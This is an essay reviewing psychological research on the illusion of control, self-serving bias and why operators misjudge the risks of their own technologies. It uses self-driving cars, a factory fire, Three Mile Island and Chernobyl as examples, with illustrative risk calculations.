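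They reported that control made risks seem smaller, while choice made them seem bigger. They attribute the effect of choice to anticipated regret. If the tourist imagines her plane crashing, she also imagines having booked the ticket, which makes the crash feel worse and therefore more threatening.

This is compatible with Starr's result because he studied which risks people accept. Someone might feel that a risk is greater because she chose it and still accept it, since she also chose the benefits.

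After Fox-Glassman and Weber adjusted for the hazards' other characteristics, their participants rated controllable hazards as riskier and voluntary ones as less risky. Nordgren and colleagues found the opposite for both. Each additional point for control on the seven-point scale was associated with a risk rating 14.7 points higher.

Nordgren and colleagues' finding is probably the better guide to gaps between how people judge their own technology and other people's. Only 33 people gave the risk ratings in the 2013 study, and it is hard to separate the effects of nine overlapping characteristics using 30 hazards. The hazards at the top of the list also explain much of the result. People rated handguns and smoking as fairly controllable and very deadly, presumably because a careful person can avoid most of the danger and many people aren't careful. Those ratings are weak evidence of how dangerous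 someone would think a gun was in her own hands.

Asking the builders of a risky technology whether they "feel in charge" mixes choice with control. A company that decides to build a dangerous system has choice, and if it can shut the system down, it also has control. If choice raises the company's estimate of the danger and control lowers it, a questionnaire that combines the two could show no effect even when control lowers the estimate considerably. People living near the system may have neither choice nor control, so they can disagree with the company about the danger even if everyone has the same technical information.

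### Giving the wheel to a machine

Self-driving cars are the closest everyday case for comparing one's own control with a machine's. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough? Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Extreme Safety Demands for Self-Driving Cars*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) studied why people want these cars to be much safer than human drivers before they will use them. They pointed to the better-than-average effect and to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs at least as well as a person.

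People's belief in their own skill can greatly raise the level of safety they require from a self-driving car. Suppose the average driver has four crashes per million miles and a self-driving car has three. The car is 25% safer than average, but a woman who thinks she has only two crashes per million miles will expect it to make her less safe. It would have to be twice as safe as the average driver just to match her estimate of her own driving. Refusing the car is sensible if that estimate is right, but if she is an average driver, she is turning down a safer car.

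*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (Rafe and Das, 2026) describes several studies that fit this account. Nees (2019) argued that drivers who think they are better than average won't be persuaded by the claim that self-driving cars are safer than the average human driver. Liu and colleagues (2020) found that people want the cars to be substantially safer than human drivers, not just equally safe. Hulse and colleagues (2018) found that pedestrians and cyclists viewed the cars more favourably than regular drivers did. Pedestrians give up no control when a car drives itself, but they also have more to fear from bad human drivers.

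None of this isolates the effect of control, because a machine differs from a human driver in many other ways. Rafe and Das note that people feel more moral outrage when a machine causes harm than when a person does, and that they prefer a human to be responsible for a crash even if the outcome is the same. A driver could dislike self-driving cars for these reasons without overestimating her own control.

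One useful check is to ask people what they want for themselves and for others, as Agarwal and De Freitas (2024) did. In nationally representative data, people preferred less automation in their own cars than in other people's. If they simply distrusted the technology, they should have wanted less of it for everyone. The difference came from flattering views of their own driving, not from their assessments of the cars' abilities.

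This shows that people treat their own driving as special, but it doesn't fully separate skill from control. A driver might keep the wheel because she thinks she drives better than the machine or because she feels safer holding it. Comparing human-driven taxis with driverless ones would help separate these reasons. A passenger controls neither taxi, so if she still prefers the human driver, her own control can't be the reason.

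Thinking badly of other drivers doesn't seem to make people much keener on AI driving either. Rafe and Das used a national Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of Americans said that people in their community were driving less safely than five years earlier. People who were more worried about dangerous driving nearby rated AI's driving ability slightly more favourably once the researchers accounted for their general attitude to AI. But they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which lowered their ratings, so the overall effect was close to zero. It was a single survey, so it can't show that worry about other drivers caused either attitude.

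### When control justifies a lower estimate

Feeling safer when in control is often rational. Globig and colleagues point out that if people can control an outcome and act to avoid it, their risk really is lower. Someone who can wash her hands and stay at home has some protection from a virus, provided she does these things.

People can give a low comparative estimate of their risk and still overestimate their absolute risk. Helweg-Larsen and colleagues surveyed 813 people whose high blood pressure was poorly controlled. On average, they thought they were less likely to have a heart attack than similar people, yet their estimates of their own risk were higher than the risk calculated from their medical details. Telling them they were too optimistic would have made their estimates less accurate.

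How much an operator should lower her estimate depends on how much of the danger she can stop, how often her attempts work, and how often she actually makes them:

**warranted risk = unstoppable risk + stoppable risk × (1 − success rate × rate of use)**

A hypothetical plant has a 10% chance of a serious accident over ten years if nobody intervenes. Four percentage points of this risk come from failures that no operator could stop, and six come from failures that an emergency shutdown could stop. The shutdown works 90% of the time. If the staff always use it when they should, the risk falls to 4 + 6 × 0.1 = 4.6%.

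But if they use it only half the time, because they notice some failures too late or hesitate to halt production, the shutdown prevents 45% of the stoppable accidents, and the risk is 4 + 6 × 0.55 = 7.3%. An operator who thinks she can stop every stoppable failure will estimate the risk at 4%, which is 3.3 points too low.

If a rival plant has the same design but no shutdown, its risk is 10%. The operator puts her own plant's risk at 4% when it is really 7.3%, so she sees a gap of 6 points, of which 2.7 are real and 3.3 come from her error about her own plant. If the rival has the same shutdown and uses it equally often, its risk is also 7.3%. If she judges the rival correctly but still puts her own plant at 4%, the entire 3.3-point gap she sees is due to bias.

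An organisation could test its staff for this by copying the driver and passenger experiment. It would give all its engineers the same description of a system and its safeguards, then tell a randomly chosen half that they would operate the shutdown themselves and the rest that an equally qualified colleague would. Both groups would estimate the chance of a serious accident. If the engineers who expected to operate the shutdown gave lower estimates on average, the system couldn't be the reason, since it would be the same for everyone. They might still think they would react faster than a colleague, so the organisation should also ask how often each operator would use the shutdown in time, and compare the answers with results from unannounced drills.

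## Checking whether the control is real

An operator who lowers her risk estimate because she feels in control is wrong only if she has less control than she thinks. Comparing drivers with passengers can't show how common this mistake is, because drivers do control their cars. Psychologists have therefore studied lotteries and other games of chance, where any feeling of control must be an error. Their most famous result has held up badly, and later work on tasks that people can partly control suggests that people with a lot of influence tend to underestimate it.

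### Langer's lottery tickets

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion in *The illusion of control* (1975). In her best-known experiment, lottery players either chose their own ticket or received one at random, and every ticket had the same chance of winning. When the experimenter later offered to buy the tickets back, the players who had chosen theirs asked for $8.67 on average, and the others $1.96. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) reports that the choosers were also twice as likely to refuse to sell.

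Langer proposed that people carry habits over from games of skill, where it helps to choose your own move, know your equipment, practise and face a weak opponent. When people meet the same cues in a game of chance, they act as if skill mattered there too. In another of her experiments, people who cut cards against a nervous opponent were more confident than those who faced a confident one, though the opponent's manner couldn't affect the cards. If Langer was right, an engineer who designed a reactor and trained on it for years would have met nearly all of these cues, and might feel in control whether or not she was.

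But a selling price is a poor measure of perceived odds. If the prices reflected only the perceived chance of winning, the choosers must have thought their tickets were more than four times as likely to win, which is hard to believe. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) suggest two other reasons for the high prices in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* The tickets carried football players, letters or symbols, so people who chose may have liked their ticket more. They may also have expected to feel worse if they sold a ticket they had picked and it then won. Roberts, Hastie and Todorov (2025) point out in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* that none of Langer's measures captured a probability that could be compared with the true one.

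The evidence for the illusion extends beyond Langer's work. In *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, Stefan and David (2013) combined later experiments on many different cues and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75), which is moderate to large. However, they warned that the experiments measured such different things that they may not all have involved the same phenomenon. *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* supports the warning, since the order of wins and losses affected how much control people felt but not how many wins they remembered. The average is therefore decent evidence that something in these experiments affects people's answers, but it doesn't show that choosing makes people overestimate their chances.

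### Repeating the experiment

In 1995 Kühberger and colleagues reported four failed attempts to reproduce the effect of choosing a ticket. They suggested that the few published successes might be exceptions among many unreported failures.

*Click'n'Roll* (Filippin and Crosetto, 2015) tested other kinds of involvement with 331 people, mostly students. They saw a screen of 100 boxes, one of which held a bomb. Each box a person collected earned ten euro cents, but anyone who had collected the bomb lost everything. In the basic version, the computer collected a box every second until the player stopped it, and an experimenter then rolled dice to place the bomb. Other versions gave players more to do without changing the odds. Some players rolled the dice themselves, in some cases after two minutes of practice, and others clicked to collect each box.

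The groups collected similar numbers of boxes, although players who felt more in control should have collected more. The average was 49 in the basic version, 50 among players who rolled the dice, 49 among those who had also practised, and 47 among those who clicked. In every group, the average estimate of the chance of avoiding the bomb was within two percentage points of the true chance.

People may still like being in control without thinking it improves their odds. Filippin and Crosetto describe an experiment by Charness and Gneezy (2010) in which 68% of people preferred to roll the die themselves when this was free, but only 9% did when it cost 5% of their money.

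Klusowski and colleagues ran the largest set of tests, with 17 experiments and 10,825 people. They had expected the effect to be robust. In one experiment, people either chose a number from one to six or received one at random, then decided how much of a 50-cent bonus to bet on it. Both groups bet 21 cents on average. The result was much the same when the odds were hard to work out or unknown, and when people rated their confidence instead of betting.

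A bet might be too crude a measure to detect a small illusion, so the researchers checked whether it responded to real control. When every number had a 35% chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents. In another version, the chances ran from 10% for number one to 60% for number six, and the players knew this. Choosers could now pick a better number, and they bet more than non-choosers, 25 cents compared with 20.

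Filippin and Crosetto suggested that real money makes the illusion disappear, which would explain why psychologists, who often use imaginary stakes, find it more often than economists do. This can't be the whole explanation, because Klusowski and colleagues also found no illusion in a task with no money at stake. People who imagined picking one of six identical-looking chocolates didn't expect to enjoy theirs more than people who imagined receiving one at random.

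### What a choice reveals

In four of their later experiments, Klusowski and colleagues did find a small difference. In one, people saw three identical boxes, one of which contained a dollar, and estimated how likely their own box was to contain it. People who had chosen their box said 35.6% on average, and people who had received one at random said 32.1%.

Choosing doesn't have to change anyone's beliefs to produce this result. Suppose 80 people out of 100 correctly think each box has a one-in-three chance. The other 20 each have a favourite, which they give a 50% chance, leaving 25% for each of the other two. If everyone chooses, these 20 take their favourites, and the average estimate for one's own box is:

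**0.8 × 33.3% + 0.2 × 50% = 36.7%**

If everyone receives a random box instead, only a third of the 20 get their favourites. The 20 therefore give an average estimate of (50 + 25 + 25) / 3 = 33.3%, the same as everyone else. This makes choosers look 3.3 points more confident than non-choosers, even though choosing has not changed anyone's beliefs about the boxes.

To test this, the researchers compared people's estimates of their favourite box's chance of winning, made before they had a box, after they had chosen one, or after they had received one at random. If choosing creates an illusion, the estimates should be highest among those who have just chosen.

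| Chance given to the favourite box | Before having a box | After choosing | After receiving one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (599 people) | 39.9% | 38.4% | 39.7% |
| Second experiment (598 people) | 38.0% | 37.3% | 40.6% |

It was lowest after choosing in both experiments, though most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. People had favourites beforehand, even though the instructions said all the boxes were equally likely to win.

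Monson and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 3,064 people and counted how many gave the boxes unequal chances. The share was 22.0% among those who had chosen a box, 22.2% among those who had received a random box, and 20.7% among those who didn't have one yet. The data were 50 times more likely if choosing a box and receiving a random one had the same effect than if their effects differed.

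Superstition predicted these irrational answers much better. People who agreed, for example, that horoscopes are right too often to be a coincidence were more likely to give unequal chances. So were people with more severe gambling problems, but having gambled in the past year made no difference.

The same sorting can happen when people choose where to work. If engineers who already think a company's reactors are the safest tend to apply there, its staff will be more confident in them than a random group of engineers, even if working there doesn't change anyone's opinion. Their confidence may or may not be well founded. To tell whether the job itself makes people more confident, the company could ask recruits to estimate the risk before they start and again a year later.

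Choosing a system can also make it look safer than it is, even when the chooser isn't superstitious about having chosen it. Klusowski and colleagues cite work by Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova (2018) showing that people are overoptimistic about what they choose because they tend to pick options they have already overestimated. In a hypothetical case, a company compares three designs, each with a true accident risk of 10%. Its estimate of each design's risk is equally likely to be 7% or 13%, so the estimates are right on average. The company builds whichever design looks safest.

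All three estimates will be 13% only one time in eight, so the average estimate for the chosen design is 7/8 × 7 + 1/8 × 13 = 7.75%. On average, the company will think its design is 2.25 percentage points safer than it is, even though its estimating method is unbiased. It can correct this by making a fresh estimate of the chosen design with new data.

Judging by these experiments, choosing a system probably doesn't create an illusion of control by itself. Klusowski and colleagues and Monson and colleagues both say that other cues on Langer's list, such as familiarity and competition, might still create one. The experiments don't suggest that building a system creates an illusion either, but they mostly tested brief choices, so there is much less evidence about building. The clicking and dice rolling that Filippin and Crosetto tested are a little closer to building something, but they took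 minutes, while building a reactor takes years.

### Good results that would have happened anyway

A stronger source of false control seems to be a run of good results. Researchers who study how people learn cause and effect measure control as the difference an action makes:

**control = chance of the outcome if you act − chance of the outcome if you don't**

If a light comes on 75% of the time whether or not someone presses a button, she has no control over it. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* reports that people in this position still tend to feel at least moderately in control, while people who see the light less often give ratings closer to zero. The feeling can also affect what people do. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, people who saw a bulb light up more often felt more control over it, and those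 who felt more control kept going longer as the rewards shrank.

This is worrying for technologies that seldom fail. An operator who runs a safety check every morning sees a good outcome nearly every time. She would see much the same thing if the check were useless, and she may never see what happens without it. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A plant with a 1% chance of a serious accident each year has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, but a plant with a 3% yearly chance still has a 74% chance.

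The order of good and bad results may matter too, though the evidence is mixed. In *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022) repeated another 1975 experiment, by Langer and Roth, in which people guess 30 coin tosses and the experimenters secretly fix the results so that everyone gets 15 right. Those who won more at the start expected to guess about six more of the next 100 tosses correctly than those who lost more at the start.

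That difference narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance, and the largest effect in their study of 289 people was 0.49 standard deviations. Stefan and David's average for this kind of experiment was 0.89, but it came from only four studies with 312 people in total. *Success-slope effects* found the opposite pattern, with people feeling most in control when their success rate rose over time.

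Roberts and colleagues have better evidence that luck affects people's expectations. In five experiments, more than 12,000 people predicted five tosses of a fair coin. There was no deception, so chance alone decided who did well. For each extra toss they guessed correctly, people expected to get 0.7 to 1.2 more of their next 20 guesses right, though the right forecast was always ten. People who had guessed more tosses correctly also made riskier bets, and those who knew more about probability were affected about as much as everyone else.

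But unlucky people went further below ten than lucky people went above it, so luck can make people too pessimistic about their abilities as well as too optimistic. An operator who has just had an accident might underestimate her control for the same reason that one with a clean record overestimates hers.

The illusion of control may not depend on vanity. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* found that people reported control over events they didn't influence mostly when their actions coincided with those events by chance. In simulations, paying attention to such coincidences was enough to produce the illusion. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* describes similar errors among people who had nothing to gain or lose. They came to believe a fake medicine worked after only hearing that someone took it and felt better.

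This affects how much of an own-other gap to call bias. An operator who sees her plant recover several times just after she intervened has some evidence of control, even if the timing was a coincidence, so her mistake may come from poor information rather than bias. The people predicting coin tosses had no such excuse, because they knew a fair coin gives everyone the same chance.

### People with a lot of control

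*The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016) explains that in any experiment where people have no control, they can only err upward, because nobody can think they have less than none. If nine people correctly say 0% and a confused tenth says 30%, the average is 3%, and the group appears to overestimate its control. Such experiments therefore can't show whether people generally overestimate their control.

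Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, also studied people with much more control. In the task Collins describes, clicking a mouse changed the colour of a screen 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. People at 0% and 15% overestimated their control, and people at 85% underestimated it. Only those at 100% judged it correctly, perhaps because a click that works every time leaves little room for doubt. The researchers concluded that people estimate their control imperfectly, and that psychologists had mistaken this for a general tendency to overestimate it because they had mostly studied people with very little control.

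Moore described a similar task, with a button and a light, in "Lucky Loonie", an episode of a Charles Schwab podcast. He attributes much of the apparent illusion of control to people's confusion about how much control they have. But he also thinks that people who intended to succeed find it easy to credit themselves when they do.

Researchers have accused Gino of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors is a site where people who published with her report who handled the data. Moore wrote there in 2024 that Gino had handled all the data files for this paper and that he had never had access to the raw data. He and his colleagues have since repeated the second of the three studies, and he says the results largely agree with the original. This makes the finding considerably more credible, but it doesn't show that the data from the other two studies are reliable.

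Newer work also suggests that people's sense of control is imprecise but related to the control they actually have. In *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, people who could control something unpleasant usually felt more control than people who couldn't, but 47.5% of those who couldn't still perceived some control.

A simple model shows how both errors could come from the same habit. Suppose people are unsure how much control they have, so they give half the weight to what they observe and half to a starting guess of 50%:

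**judged control = ½ × true control + ½ × 50%**

The model predicts that someone whose true control is 15% will estimate it at about 33%, and someone whose true control is 85% will estimate it at about 68%. These figures are illustrative and don't come from the experiments. The model is wrong at 100%, where it predicts an estimate of 75% but people judged their control correctly.

We can work out the effect on risk estimates for the hypothetical plant described earlier, which has four percentage points of unstoppable risk and six of stoppable risk. Control now means the share of stoppable accidents that the staff would actually prevent.

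| True control | Judged control | Warranted risk | Judged risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 33% | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| 85% | 68% | 4.9% | 5.9% |

The operator with little control has an illusion of control and underestimates her risk by about one point, while the operator with a lot of control overestimates her risk by about as much. Telling the second operator that people tend to overestimate their control would make her estimate worse.

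The gap between the plants also shrinks. The better plant is 4.2 points safer, but its operator would see a gap of only about 2.1 points if she judged both plants this way. So an operator who says her plant is safer can be understating the difference.

However, an operator usually knows more about her own plant than about a rival's. Suppose both plants prevent 85% of stoppable accidents. She correctly puts her own plant's risk at 4.9%, but she knows little about the rival, so she assumes its control is closer to the middle of the range and puts its risk at 5.9%. She then sees a one-point gap where none exists. The gap comes from a difference in information, although it looks like self-flattery.

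If both plants prevented only 15%, the same reasoning would make her think the rival was safer. A well-informed operator should therefore judge her own plant safer when control is good across the industry and her rival's safer when it is poor. If she still thinks her own plant is safer when control is poor, something else is affecting her judgement, possibly an illusion of control.

### Finding out how much control there is

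To judge whether an operator has an illusion of control, we need to know how much control she actually has. In *Lucky Loonie*, Moore advises working out exactly how an action would produce its effect. For a shutdown, a sensor has to detect the failure, someone has to respond in time, and the switch has to work. If these steps succeed 95%, 90% and 90% of the time, each given that the earlier steps worked, the shutdown works about 77% of the time. An operator who considers only the switch will overestimate this as 90%.

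A plausible mechanism still needs testing, ideally by comparing what happens with and without the action. Organisations often skip this. In *Illusions of Control*, Moore writes that companies almost never run proper experiments on whether their advertising works. When eBay ran one, it found that its advertising might be losing money.

The operator of a dangerous plant can stage faults and count how often the staff stop them, though she can't switch off the safeguards to see what happens. Testing control this way may take more drills than people expect. A shutdown procedure that fails one time in seven still has almost a 5% chance of working 20 times in a row, so 20 successful drills don't comfortably rule out a failure rate that high. For a failure rate of 1%, reaching even that level of confidence takes about 300 successes in a row. The result also covers only the kinds of fault that someone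 thought to stage.

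## Checking how each side explains accidents

Accidents can reveal faults that nobody thought to include in a drill, so they are valuable evidence of how safe a technology is, provided people interpret them fairly. An operator who blames her own accidents on bad luck and a rival's on carelessness will learn little from either. The gap between how risky she thinks her own technology is and how risky she thinks her rival's is may also grow with every accident, whoever has it.

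The best-known theory of why people might do this, actor-observer asymmetry, has turned out to be mostly wrong. Self-serving bias has much better support.

### Actors and observers

In 1971, the psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own actions by the situation and other people's by character. They suggested that differences in what people notice and know both contribute. A driver who runs a red light is watching the road, not herself, and she knows that she normally stops.

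Textbooks treated the actor-observer asymmetry as settled for decades. Then Malle (2006), in *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution*, combined 173 published studies and found average effects between −0.016 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on how they were calculated. Even the largest is less than half of what psychologists usually call a small effect. A follow-up paper, *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007), reports that correcting for possible publication bias reduced the average to zero.

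But the average combines opposite results for good and bad events, which roughly cancelled out. When something bad happened, people tended to blame the situation for their own behaviour and character for other people's, but the pattern reversed when something good happened.

Accidents are bad events, so a study of accidents alone could seem to confirm Jones and Nisbett's claim. Clean safety records are a better test. Malle's results suggest that operators will more often credit themselves for clean records, as self-serving bias predicts.

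### Reasons and causal histories

Malle and colleagues think researchers had been sorting explanations into the wrong categories. They compare "she yelled at him because he broke the window" with "she yelled at him because it was so hot outside". In the older theory, both are situational explanations. But the broken window was her reason for yelling, and she had it in mind when she yelled. She may not have thought about the heat at all. Malle and colleagues call the heat part of the "causal history" of her reasons, a category that also includes personality, upbringing and culture.

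Using these categories, they found three differences between how people explain their own deliberate actions and other people's. The examples below involve an engineer who skipped a safety check.

| What differs | The engineer's explanation | An onlooker's explanation | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason or causal history | "The sensor was giving false alarms" | "That plant has a sloppy culture" | 0.69 |
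| Belief or desire | "The sensor was giving false alarms" | "He wanted to go home" | 0.40 |
| Stating a belief as fact or as a belief | "The sensor was giving false alarms" | "He thought the sensor was giving false alarms" | 0.45 |

The averages come from nine studies with more than 1,300 participants and 8,000 explanations. In the same data, the traditional difference between blaming the person and blaming the situation was close to zero, so the new theory fit much better. Malle's own laboratory ran all nine studies, so independent replications would make the result more convincing.

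If companies explain accidents with the same self-serving bias, a company will describe its own accident as a series of understandable decisions and a rival's as the product of a bad culture. Every statement in both accounts could be true, and a reader who compared them would still think the rival was more reckless.

Outsiders can often supply the missing reasons if they try. In one experiment, students told a story from their lives and then explained some of their actions in it. Other students, who didn't know them, listened to a recording and explained the same actions. The storytellers gave relatively more reasons than the listeners, by 1.03 standard deviations. When the researchers asked a different group of listeners to make the storyteller look good, the estimated difference from ordinary storytellers fell to 0.20.

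These figures are imprecise because there were only 29 pairs. But the experiment suggests a quick exercise for a company judging a rival's accident. The company could ask a few of its engineers to explain the accident as if they were defending the rival, then check how much of its original explanation still seems right.

### Taking credit and avoiding blame

Self-serving bias is much larger than the asymmetry that Jones and Nisbett proposed. In *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) combined 266 studies and found an average effect size of 0.96. People were more likely to attribute good events than bad ones to something lasting about themselves that affected many parts of their lives. If the scores for both kinds of event follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen explanation of a good event would score higher on this kind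 of attribution than one of a bad event about 75% of the time.

The bias varied between cultures, averaging 1.05 in American samples, 0.70 in other Western samples and 0.30 in Asian samples. Heine and Hamamura (2007) combined cross-cultural studies of how positively people view themselves and found a sharper contrast, with an effect of 0.87 among Westerners and −0.01 among East Asians.

"Asian" is too broad a category for predicting what a particular country's engineers will do. *Culture moderates the self-serving bias* compared 195 students in India with 162 in Canada. The Indian students mentioned circumstances more often, as one might expect in a less individualistic culture, but they also showed a stronger self-serving bias.

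People's explanations may be correct even when they fit the pattern these studies show. Suppose 100 pieces of equipment fail at a plant in a year, and the staff catch 95 of the failures before they do any harm. The staff are right to take credit for the 95 and to say that faulty equipment started the other five. People who try to prevent accidents tend to have more influence on the successes than on the failures.

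A better sign of bias is that the staff judge a rival by a rule they don't apply to themselves, for example, if they call its 95 catches lucky and its five misses incompetent. Checking for this requires asking them about successes and failures at both plants. Asking only about accidents could make an honest account of bad equipment look like an excuse.

### From "me" to "us"

People also make excuses for their groups. Athletes credit their team for its wins and blame outside factors for its losses about as strongly as they do with their own results. The average effect is roughly 0.6 in both cases.

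In 1979, the psychologist Thomas Pettigrew proposed that prejudiced people make an "ultimate attribution error" by blaming a disliked group's character when a member does something bad and explaining away good behaviour as an exception, luck, unusual effort or the pressure of the situation. He drew on a 1974 study by Donald Taylor and Vaishna Jaggi, in which Hindu office workers in India tended to explain other Hindus' good behaviour by character and their bad behaviour by circumstances. They explained Muslims' behaviour less favourably.

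Miles Hewstone reviewed the research in 1990 and found only partial support for the idea that people explain events in their own group's favour. They often did so when explaining good and bad acts, and they tended to attribute another group's failures to lack of ability and its successes to luck, effort or an easy task. They also preferred explanations of group differences that flattered their own group. But the bias usually appeared on only some of a study's measures, so it isn't universal.

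People who are modest about themselves could still be biased in favor of their group. Heine and Lehman tested this in 1997 by comparing how Japanese and Canadian students rated their relatives and universities. The Japanese students gave less flattering ratings, so their modesty seemed to extend to their groups. However, rating one's university is different from explaining a meltdown at one's own reactor, so the finding may not apply to accidents.

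### A fire that "couldn't happen here"

In *Behind Human Error* (2010), Woods, Dekker and Cook describe how a group can fail to learn from someone else's accident. A chemical fire broke out at a large American factory while workers were maintaining an expensive machine. Automatic systems cut off the chemicals and put the fire out. The fire injured nobody but may have cost more than a million dollars.

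Investigators searching the company's files found that a very similar fire had occurred at one of its plants in another country earlier that year. The official report on that fire circulated slowly, but this made little difference, because the relevant people at the American plant had heard about the fire informally as soon as it happened. They reviewed it and noted that the other plant was abroad, used a slightly different model of the machine and had different systems for containing fires. They decided that a similar fire couldn't happen at their plant, and did not look more widely for hazards there.

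The American workers had blamed the overseas fire on workers who were less skilled, motivated and careful than they were. After their own plant had a fire, workers on a different shift said much the same about the shift that had it. Both shifts worked in the same area of the same building, so they differed in little except the workers themselves. There was no evidence that skill differed much between the shifts or the countries, and one of the workers involved in the fire was among the better ones.

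Richard Cook and David Woods, who studied the fire as outside consultants, called this habit "distancing through differencing" in a 2006 account. People focus on how another organisation differs from theirs, so they find few lessons in its accidents.

The official investigation mostly looked at the machine, the maintenance procedures and the workers. It found, for example, that the chemical lines had labels outside the machine but none inside, where the maintenance took place. Cook and Woods found wider problems. The company made employees work in pairs so that one could watch the other for mistakes. But one sometimes had to read instructions from a screen, and at other times they had to stand on opposite sides of the machine, so better workers would have had the same trouble.

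The company took safety seriously and had an excellent record, which may have made things worse. Fires had become so rare that many operators had never seen one, and most of the people who remembered them had moved into management.

This is one case at an unnamed company. Cook had warned the factory about this type of problem a few weeks before the fire, so he may have been inclined to see it there. We also hear more about dismissed warnings that came true than about the many that never did. A factory can't review all its operations after every fire elsewhere in the world, but a sensible wish to save time doesn't easily explain the contempt between shifts.

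### Which differences would have stopped it?

Woods and colleagues recommend looking for similarities beneath the surface differences. This is good advice, but a determined critic can find similarities between any two organisations, so it is more useful to ask which of the listed differences would have prevented the same accident here.

To check whether a difference would have prevented an accident, someone can list the steps of the accident and put each difference beside the step it would have prevented. Being in America would have prevented none of the steps at the factory. A different system for containing fires could reduce the damage, but only after a fire had started. The different model of machine might have mattered, so someone needed to check whether its chemicals could escape in the same way.

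A difference that can break the accident sequence still has to work reliably. Suppose, judging from a rival's accident, that a similar plant has a 2% chance of the same accident over ten years. An automatic shutdown that would stop the accident three times out of four lowers that chance to 0.5%. Listing five more differences that wouldn't have prevented any step leaves it at 0.5%, although the longer list will probably make the staff feel safer.

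### Three Mile Island

The worst accident in American nuclear power history began on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but an indicator in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island* attributes the accident to faulty equipment, design problems and operators' mistakes.

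The American industry had received an earlier warning. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, described a similar event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. The same kind of valve stuck open, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the problem in about 20 minutes, with the reactor at only 9% power, and the core was unharmed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Pennsylvania accident.

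Low power made the Ohio event much less dangerous, but it did not stop the valve from sticking or the operators from misunderstanding what they saw. Anyone who treated the good outcome as proof of good control was overlooking the luck of running at low power.

According to Woods and colleagues, the industry had prepared for large equipment failures but not for several small ones combined with human misjudgements. It made real improvements after the accident, including new sensors and better guidance for operators, but gradually returned to treating safety as purely technical. Woods and colleagues think the label "human error" encourages this, because a company that blames its operators can retrain or punish them and change nothing else.

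Self-serving bias is harder to identify in organisations. A company that blames its own employees seems to be accepting fault, but its managers and designers may be protecting themselves. An investigator has to ask who within the organisation gave the explanation and who avoids blame because of it.

### Chernobyl

Outsiders struggled to judge Soviet reactors largely because they lacked information. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's 'Three Mile Island'?* reported a rumour in 1980 about an accident at the Beloyarsk plant in which drunkenness had supposedly played a part. The Soviet authorities had never released their findings, and the newspaper admitted that little information was available. An American who read this and worried more about Soviet reactors wasn't necessarily biased, since hidden accidents are a fair reason to distrust a clean record.

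Soviet officials expressed great confidence in their reactors even after Three Mile Island. In February 1986, the magazine *Soviet Life* quoted Vitali Sklyarov, Ukraine's minister of power and electrification, as saying that the odds of a meltdown were one in 10,000 years. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, exploded about two months later.

At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts mainly blamed the operators, who had broken rules during a test. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), largely accepted this at first. In 1992 it revised its account in a report, INSAG-7, giving much more weight to the reactor's design and to poor safety practices throughout the Soviet nuclear industry.

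Two features of the design were especially dangerous. Graphite slowed the neutrons that sustained the chain reaction, while the cooling water mostly absorbed neutrons, so the reaction could speed up when the water turned to steam. The control rods also had graphite sections, so inserting them from their highest position during an emergency shutdown could raise the power at the bottom of the core in the first few seconds.

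Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania noticed the problem with the rods in 1983. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes but did not make them. INSAG-7 says there was apparently a widespread view that the conditions in which the problem mattered would never occur. The plants all had the same type of reactor, so no difference in design protected them. They relied on the belief that their operators would never let those conditions arise.

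Western operators had a much better argument when they said that their reactors couldn't explode as Chernobyl had. In most Western reactors, water both cools the core and slows the neutrons, so boiling it away weakens the chain reaction, which removes an essential step in the Chernobyl accident. Most Western reactors also had a strong containment building. Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl & Three Mile Island* notes that people living near Three Mile Island received very little radiation.

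However, the claim that American reactors were different was too broad, because these differences applied to the commercial reactors but not to every American reactor. The IAEA's 1986 Bulletin describes safety reviews of reactors belonging to the United States government, including the N-reactor in Washington State, which had some design features in common with Chernobyl's. It also used graphite and lacked a full containment building. The Department of Energy shut it down for safety work in January 1987 and never returned it to production.

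A better design would not have stopped people from running a poorly planned test or switching off safety systems, and those lessons applied to both the Soviet Union and the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seen Reassessing Nuclear Safety* reported that the American regulator Frederick Bernthal, after two weeks in the Soviet Union in 1987, told reporters that Soviet experts were reassessing safety much as Americans had after Three Mile Island. They planned faster control rods, which would directly address one of the steps that led to the Chernobyl explosion.

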